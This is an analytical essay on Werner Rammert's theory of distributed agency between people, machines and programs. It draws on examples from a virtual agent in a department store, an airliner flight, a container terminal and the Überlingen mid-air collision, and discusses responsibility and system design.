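Two recordings show department store visitors interacting with Max, a human-sized virtual agent on a large screen. Visitors type, and Max answers with speech and gestures. In a guessing game, Max asks whether the animal the player has in mind has a mane. A player called Dave types "pardon?", and Max repeats the question word for word. After a pause, Dave types "no", and the game continues.

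Sonja gets the same question and does not understand it either, but she asks the people behind her what the animal is supposed to have. They repeat the word "mane", and she types her answer. Dave treats Max as a partner who can clear up a misunderstanding, whereas Sonja leaves Max out until she has solved the problem.

The third recording shows Rikke, who has a brain injury, trying out a new walking aid with a physiotherapist. The device sways and is hard to steer. The physiotherapist calls it "a bit alive", and Rikke agrees. Krummheuer concludes that they first treat the device as a participant with a role in the walking, and then as an opponent when it fails in that role. They never treat it as someone to talk to.

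The recordings support the claim that people establish what a technology is to them during an exchange. They also show that a device's abilities do not determine this. Max asked both players the same question, but each treated Max differently. The walking aid, which Rammert would class as passive, was treated as an opponent.

Krummheuer objects that in Rammert's model, as in actor-network theory, the researcher defines what counts as agency instead of finding out what the participants think. But a designer needs to know both what a device can do and how its users see it, and can learn little about a walking aid's abilities from the remark that it is "a bit alive". Krummheuer's three recordings, all of people trying out unfamiliar technology, show that people sometimes treat devices this way, but not how common it is.

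### Exchange without understanding

Max can repeat a question about manes without understanding what a mane is. One could therefore object to the idea of interactivity on the grounds that a program cannot take part in an exchange of meaning if it understands nothing.

Rammert concedes that a chess program cannot literally intend to win, but as a pragmatist he wants researchers to study observable practice rather than intentions. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer add that intelligence arises between units rather than inside one of them. In their example, a person, a computer and a search engine together form an intelligent unit, comparable to a person with a reference book. The comparison weakens their case because a reference book does not take part in a conversation.

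Krummheuer's recording of Dave supports Rammert better. Dave paused before answering, and she suspects he did not understand the repeated question either, yet "no" was a suitable answer and the game continued. If people can keep an exchange going without understanding every move, a program's lack of understanding does not rule it out as a participant.

Mead, however, required more than moves that fit together. He thought that fighting dogs respond to each other's gestures without meaning anything by them, and that a gesture becomes a meaningful sign only when whoever makes it anticipates how the other will take it. ELIZA, like the dogs, did not meet this standard. A software agent that models its user does anticipate responses in a practical sense, and current chatbots do this far better than the agents Rammert knew. Whether that is enough if the program experiences nothing is a question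 about consciousness that observing the interaction cannot answer.

Rammert can leave that question open because a program's response can change the meaning of what a person has done even if the program understands nothing. For example, when a user tells a computer to delete a document and a confirmation prompt appears, the user may notice that they have picked the wrong file. They now see their instruction as a mistake and cancel it.

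## Flying an aircraft as the work of a hybrid constellation

In 2008 Rammert asked who or what is acting when an airliner takes two hundred tourists to Tenerife. This is harder to answer than when a user deletes a file with one program, because a flight involves hundreds of people, devices and programs. Rammert used this thought experiment to argue that we must settle what counts as the unit that acts before we can find where the action is.

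### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

Rammert drew up three lists of candidates and put a question mark after every entry.

| People and organisations | Machines | Programs and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Jet engines | Autopilot |
| Co-pilot | Elevator and rudder | Navigation system and its charts |
| Radio operator | Radio set | Signals and codes |
| Air traffic controller | Radar | Screening of radar data |
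| Tourist office | Booking terminal | Reservation system |
| Airline | Aviation technology | Plans for research and development |
| Aviation industry | Air traffic system | Infrastructure roadmaps |

Rammert expects social scientists to name the pilot as the one who flies the aircraft, since the pilot knows the destination, weighs possible interventions and, being in command, can answer for the flight. But accidents have shown that an exchange between pilot and co-pilot, or between pilot and controller, can decide whether two aircraft collide. The airline also chose the route and the departure time. Rammert therefore finds four possible units among the people alone: a single person, the crew, the scattered group who divide the work between cockpit and ground, and the company, whose plan the crew merely carry out.

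Engineers would point to the engines, the rudder, and the radio and radar equipment that helps the aircraft find its position. Rammert thinks these devices add little as long as they only cause effects, which is the lowest of his levels of agency. Programs contribute more, because for most of the flight the autopilot, which consists of many programs, measures, computes and corrects altitude, speed and direction. An automatic landing system sometimes even restricts the pilot's ability to intervene.

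In 2003 Rammert considered the traditional answer to the question of who flies a plane, which is that the pilot flies and the aircraft functions. He wrote that this may have been right for a short time in the pioneering days but is false for modern aviation. Calling it false goes too far, because the captain still has command, and someone who asks who is flying the plane may be asking who has command. The answer is incomplete only as a description of how the flight comes about.

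### From one actor to many places of agency

Rammert completes the description by giving up the search for a single point where the action starts. He draws on a distinction that Steve Fuller, a philosopher and sociologist of science, made in 1994. In "agency ex nihilo", an "ego" starts an action from nothing, as God creates the world. In "agency in medias res", an action takes shape among other activities already under way.

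Rammert reports that Fuller's evidence includes patent law. Although inventing looks highly individual, inventors may exploit their patents only for a limited time. Fuller explains this limit by the contributions of earlier generations and contemporaries. The limit fits Fuller's view but does not prove it, because lawmakers have a simpler reason for setting one, which is to reward inventors without shutting everyone else out forever.

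Rammert uses Descartes to show that naming one author leaves out many of the activities involved. We credit Descartes with the thought "I think, therefore I am", but he drew on other thinkers' arguments and had to write the sentence down. Dozens of printers then printed it, and hundreds of professors taught it to thousands of students. Rammert calls naming one author an efficient strategy for teaching because it reduces complexity, but he wants researchers to follow an action to all the places where it happens. For a flight, they would also have to trace the earlier work of the people who laid out the air routes, wrote the navigation programs, trained the crew and serviced the aircraft.

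### From people alone to a hybrid constellation

Rammert combines the study of people in organisations and the study of devices in technical systems into one account. His unit of action is the hybrid constellation, which consists of people, machines and programs, the pattern that connects them, and the level of agency that each has in a given situation. These levels can change during a flight. In an automatic landing, the program does more and the pilot less than in a manual one, although the contributors are the same.

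Others had already connected technology and social organisation. The Tavistock Institute in London wanted employers to adapt technology and the social organisation of work to each other. In 1979 the German philosopher of technology Günter Ropohl described "sociotechnical systems" in which people and technical objects form one unit of action. Rammert objects that Ropohl adds subsystems together instead of studying how they interact. He also thinks Ropohl concentrates on which human functions a machine can replace, and neglects delegation and how units partly organise their own coordination.

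In *Unsicherheit trotz Sicherheitstechnik?* (2014, "Insecurity despite Safety Technology?"), Rammert explains why he prefers "constellation" to "system". People who speak of a system tend to assume order and control, so they lose more trust in the technology than they should when something surprises them. He uses "constellation" to mean an arrangement that people have tried out at a particular time and place, and whose parts may fit together more or less well.

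Rammert uses air traffic as an example. He argues that it can span the world and still be safe mainly because nobody designed it or runs it as a single uniform system. Some operations depend tightly on one another and others only loosely, and buffers and reserves help absorb disturbances. But aviation also owes much of its safety to uniform rules, such as standard radio phrases and checklists, so it is better evidence for a mixture of tight and loose connections than for loose ones alone.

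Rammert does not want to describe every action in this way. In 2008 he limited the concept to certain conditions:

- Human actions, machine operations and programmed activities form a "seamless web".
- People can perform the action, such as flying an Airbus or searching millions of books, only with the help of hundreds of other units.
- Programs carry out delegated actions, can do so in more than one way, and work in open systems that arise from their interactions.

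Rammert does not specify whether an action must meet all three conditions. The condition about programs narrows the concept most, since building a medieval cathedral also took hundreds of contributors. In 2003 he had been less strict, describing even hammering as an action spread over the carpenter, the hammer, the nail, the wall and the traditions of the trade. Under the 2008 conditions, the concept is not needed to describe a carpenter hammering.

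*Agency without Actors?* (2012), which includes Rammert's chapter on distributed agency, discusses the more basic question of whether nonhumans are active and, if so, in what ways.

### From hierarchy to framed interactivity

Constellations with the same members can work very differently, depending on how the members coordinate. Rammert compares two modes of coordination, drawing on a distinction from the sociology of organisations.

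| Feature | Hierarchy | Framed interactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Division of tasks | Units with specialised functions | Activities spread over fragmented units |
| Organisation | Mechanical, bureaucratic | Organic, open |
| Order of work | One step after another | Parallel processes |
| Connection | Tight | Loose |
| Rules | Fixed and general | Flexible and specific to the situation |
| Control | Programmed in advance | Units adapt themselves within a frame |

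In a hierarchy, each unit has its own function, and work passes along a chain set in advance. Rammert gives the example of a ship, where the chain of command runs unambiguously up to the captain. Hierarchy works best where inputs, routines and surroundings stay the same, as in mass production. For a long time, engineers thought it was the only way to build machines.

In framed interactivity, the units work side by side, often separately, but still in relation to the whole. Designers set only the frame, and the units reach solutions by adjusting to one another within it. Research departments work more like this. Most modern organisations mix the modes, mechanising their routine tasks and handling changing conditions more flexibly.

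Rammert models this looser mode on a study of navigation by Edwin Hutchins, a psychologist and ethnographer. Hutchins examined how Polynesian sailors crossed the Pacific without sophisticated instruments, and how the navigation team of an American warship steered through the narrow entrance to San Diego harbour with a damaged nautical system. In Rammert's description of such work, one person looks for landmarks, another measures angles, another draws a line on the chart, and others count, pass on the data and correct them. Hutchins found that nobody had to plan this arrangement. The team members had overlapping tasks, experimented, and gradually settled into a common frame.

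A warship is an odd model for an alternative to hierarchy, because its sailors had ranks. They also had training and already knew how to fix a position, so much of the frame existed before the equipment failed. The study shows that people can reorganise their work inside a hierarchy, but not that programs can.

Rammert wrote in 2008 that designers rarely used framed interactivity for technology, because it departs from the familiar relation of master and slave. Developers now regularly let teams of AI agents divide a task among themselves.

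An automated container terminal in Hamburg is a closer test, because its machines coordinated with one another. The sociologists Stephan Cramer and Johannes Weyer studied it for a chapter in *Gesellschaft und die Macht der Technik* ("Society and the Power of Technology", Dolata and Werle, 2007). Fifty-three driverless vehicles carried containers between fourteen storage blocks and fourteen quay cranes. Staff planned the loading of each ship, and programs then assigned the transport jobs, worked out routes and tracked the vehicles. Each vehicle reserved the ground around it, so collisions were almost impossible.

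When four neighbouring cranes worked close together, however, traffic was too dense for the vehicles to turn off beside the crane they had just served, so they drove on to the end of the row and bunched up there. The operators had not expected this, although they could explain it afterwards. Until programmers fixed the problem in the software, the operators improvised by marking the ground at the end of the row as closed. The jam could form without any vehicle failing, so checking the vehicles one by one would not have explained it.

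Cramer and Weyer are less hopeful than Rammert about what such arrangements do to people. Rammert wrote in 2008 that the user of advanced technology is neither its master nor its slave. Cramer and Weyer think people increasingly watch systems they do not understand and have to adapt to them. Reliable automation also deprives people of the practice they need for emergencies. Cramer and Weyer therefore add the mixing of people and technical agents to the risk factors that the American sociologist Charles Perrow had identified, tight coupling and complexity.

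### The collision at Überlingen

Air traffic also combines the two modes. Controllers on the ground direct aircraft centrally. Cramer and Weyer explain that aviation authorities added a decentralised mode with TCAS, a collision-avoidance system through which aircraft coordinate evasive manoeuvres directly with each other.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace managed from Zurich. A controller there told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance system called for a climb, while the one in the Boeing called for a descent. The Boeing's crew followed their system and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

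The Russian crew can be faulted for descending when the collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, but climbing would have meant disobeying the controller. Their descent was dangerous only because the Boeing was descending too. If the Boeing had stayed level, the same manoeuvre would probably have kept the aircraft apart.

In its 2004 report, the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation named the crew's descent and the controller's late reaction as immediate causes. It also named organizational causes. The aviation authorities had not properly integrated the collision-avoidance system into air traffic, and the rules for its use were incomplete and partly contradictory. For years, the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated having only one controller at work during quiet periods at night.

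Rammert's concept helps to connect these findings. The onboard systems correctly coordinated a climb for one aircraft and a descent for the other, but the controller had no part in that exchange and no display of its result. Central control and mutual adjustment operated at the same time, and no clear frame gave either priority. "Pilot error" does not explain how two correctly working devices and a crew that obeyed its controller could contribute to a collision.

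The concept deserves only part of the credit, because the investigators found the gaps in rules and staffing without it. The remedy was also more hierarchical than the idea of framed interactivity might suggest. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system when its instructions conflict with a controller's, so that nobody has to decide which takes priority in the last seconds.

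Rammert also objects to treating people mainly as a source of error. They notice problems, improvise and repair, and he thinks these abilities have surely prevented serious damage more often than tiredness and bad decisions have caused it, though he gives no figures. At Überlingen, controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried to telephone Zurich, but they could not get through during work on the telephone system, so their alertness did not help.

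### Where the list ends

The lists of contributors to the Tenerife flight range from the pilot to the tourist office and research plans. One could add the school where the pilot learned to read. If every contributor belongs to the unit of action, the unit has no boundary, and saying that the constellation flew the plane tells us little.

Rammert gives no rule for when to stop adding units to the constellation, and agency in medias res makes this harder because earlier activities always lead back to still earlier ones. His other ideas suggest that a researcher could include only units that were able to behave otherwise during the flight and that changed what others did. This rule would include the autopilot and the controller but exclude the research plans. However, it would also exclude the staffing policy at Überlingen, which managers had accepted long before the collision.

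A pragmatist can answer that the boundary depends on the question. Someone investigating a collision needs the staffing policy and can ignore the tourist office, but the reverse may be true for an overbooked flight. This is sensible, but it weakens Rammert's position. He presents the hybrid constellation as the adequate unit of action, as if researchers could find it ready-made, but if its boundary depends on their question, they draw it themselves.

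### Who has to answer

Rammert treats legal responsibility as a separate question from who contributes to an action, which is why he found it banal that an autopilot bears none. Spreading agency across a hundred units therefore need not dissolve responsibility, even though each person involved can point to the other ninety-nine. Consistent with his remarks on Descartes, people can credit or blame one person for practical reasons while a sociologist describes everyone's contribution.

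The aftermath of the Überlingen mid-air collision supports Rammert up to a point. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air navigation company of negligent homicide, three of them managers. The court considered a wide enough range of causes to include people who were not at the controls, and it could still identify the individuals responsible.

But the two questions overlap. Rammert wrote in 2014 that distributing operations among people, machines and symbols also sets different degrees of responsibility. Cramer and Weyer describe how pilots who gain more freedom in navigation and collision avoidance also take on more responsibility. Handing a task to a program therefore changes what the people around it can fairly be held responsible for. In the 2025 book, Rammert addresses both questions together by discussing how autonomy and control are "distributed and attributed". The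 earlier texts contain no method for deciding who should be responsible for what.

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, bring responsibility into the concept of agency. They write about automation in therapy and use "co-agency" to describe how people and machines jointly produce responsible action. Like Rammert, they hold that agency emerges from relations within a mixed arrangement. They also find both intended and determined forms of action in both humans and machines. This view suits treatment that goes well only if everyone and everything involved contributes. But when a patient is harmed, someone has to answer for it, and knowing that people and machines produced the treatment together is not enough to identify who.

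### Advice for designers

In 2003 Rammert criticised two habits that make it harder to distribute activities and autonomy well. Engineers tend to remove opportunities for human intervention by adding automation, while critics of technology want to let people intervene as freely as possible. He answered the critics by asking readers to imagine an aircraft with an emergency-landing brake.

He also recommends comparing whole constellations with one another. For example, comparing people who have books and tables of contents with people who have computers and databases is more useful than comparing a person with a computer.

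By 2014 Rammert had more specific advice for designers. They should prefer resilient connections to rigid chains, try out how the parts fit instead of adapting one side to the other, and keep a fallback for when technology fails. They should also avoid reflexively adding technology after every failure, because each new safeguard is another part that can interfere with the rest. The collision-avoidance system at Überlingen was one such safeguard. Rammert concludes that "safe enough" is better than "completely safe".

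A designer still cannot tell from this how much autonomy to give an autopilot. Rammert expects engineers and social scientists to find out together, by adjusting the arrangement step by step in practice. Airlines cannot do much of this with passengers on board, so they would have to experiment largely in simulators, which contain only the parts of the constellation that someone thought to include.
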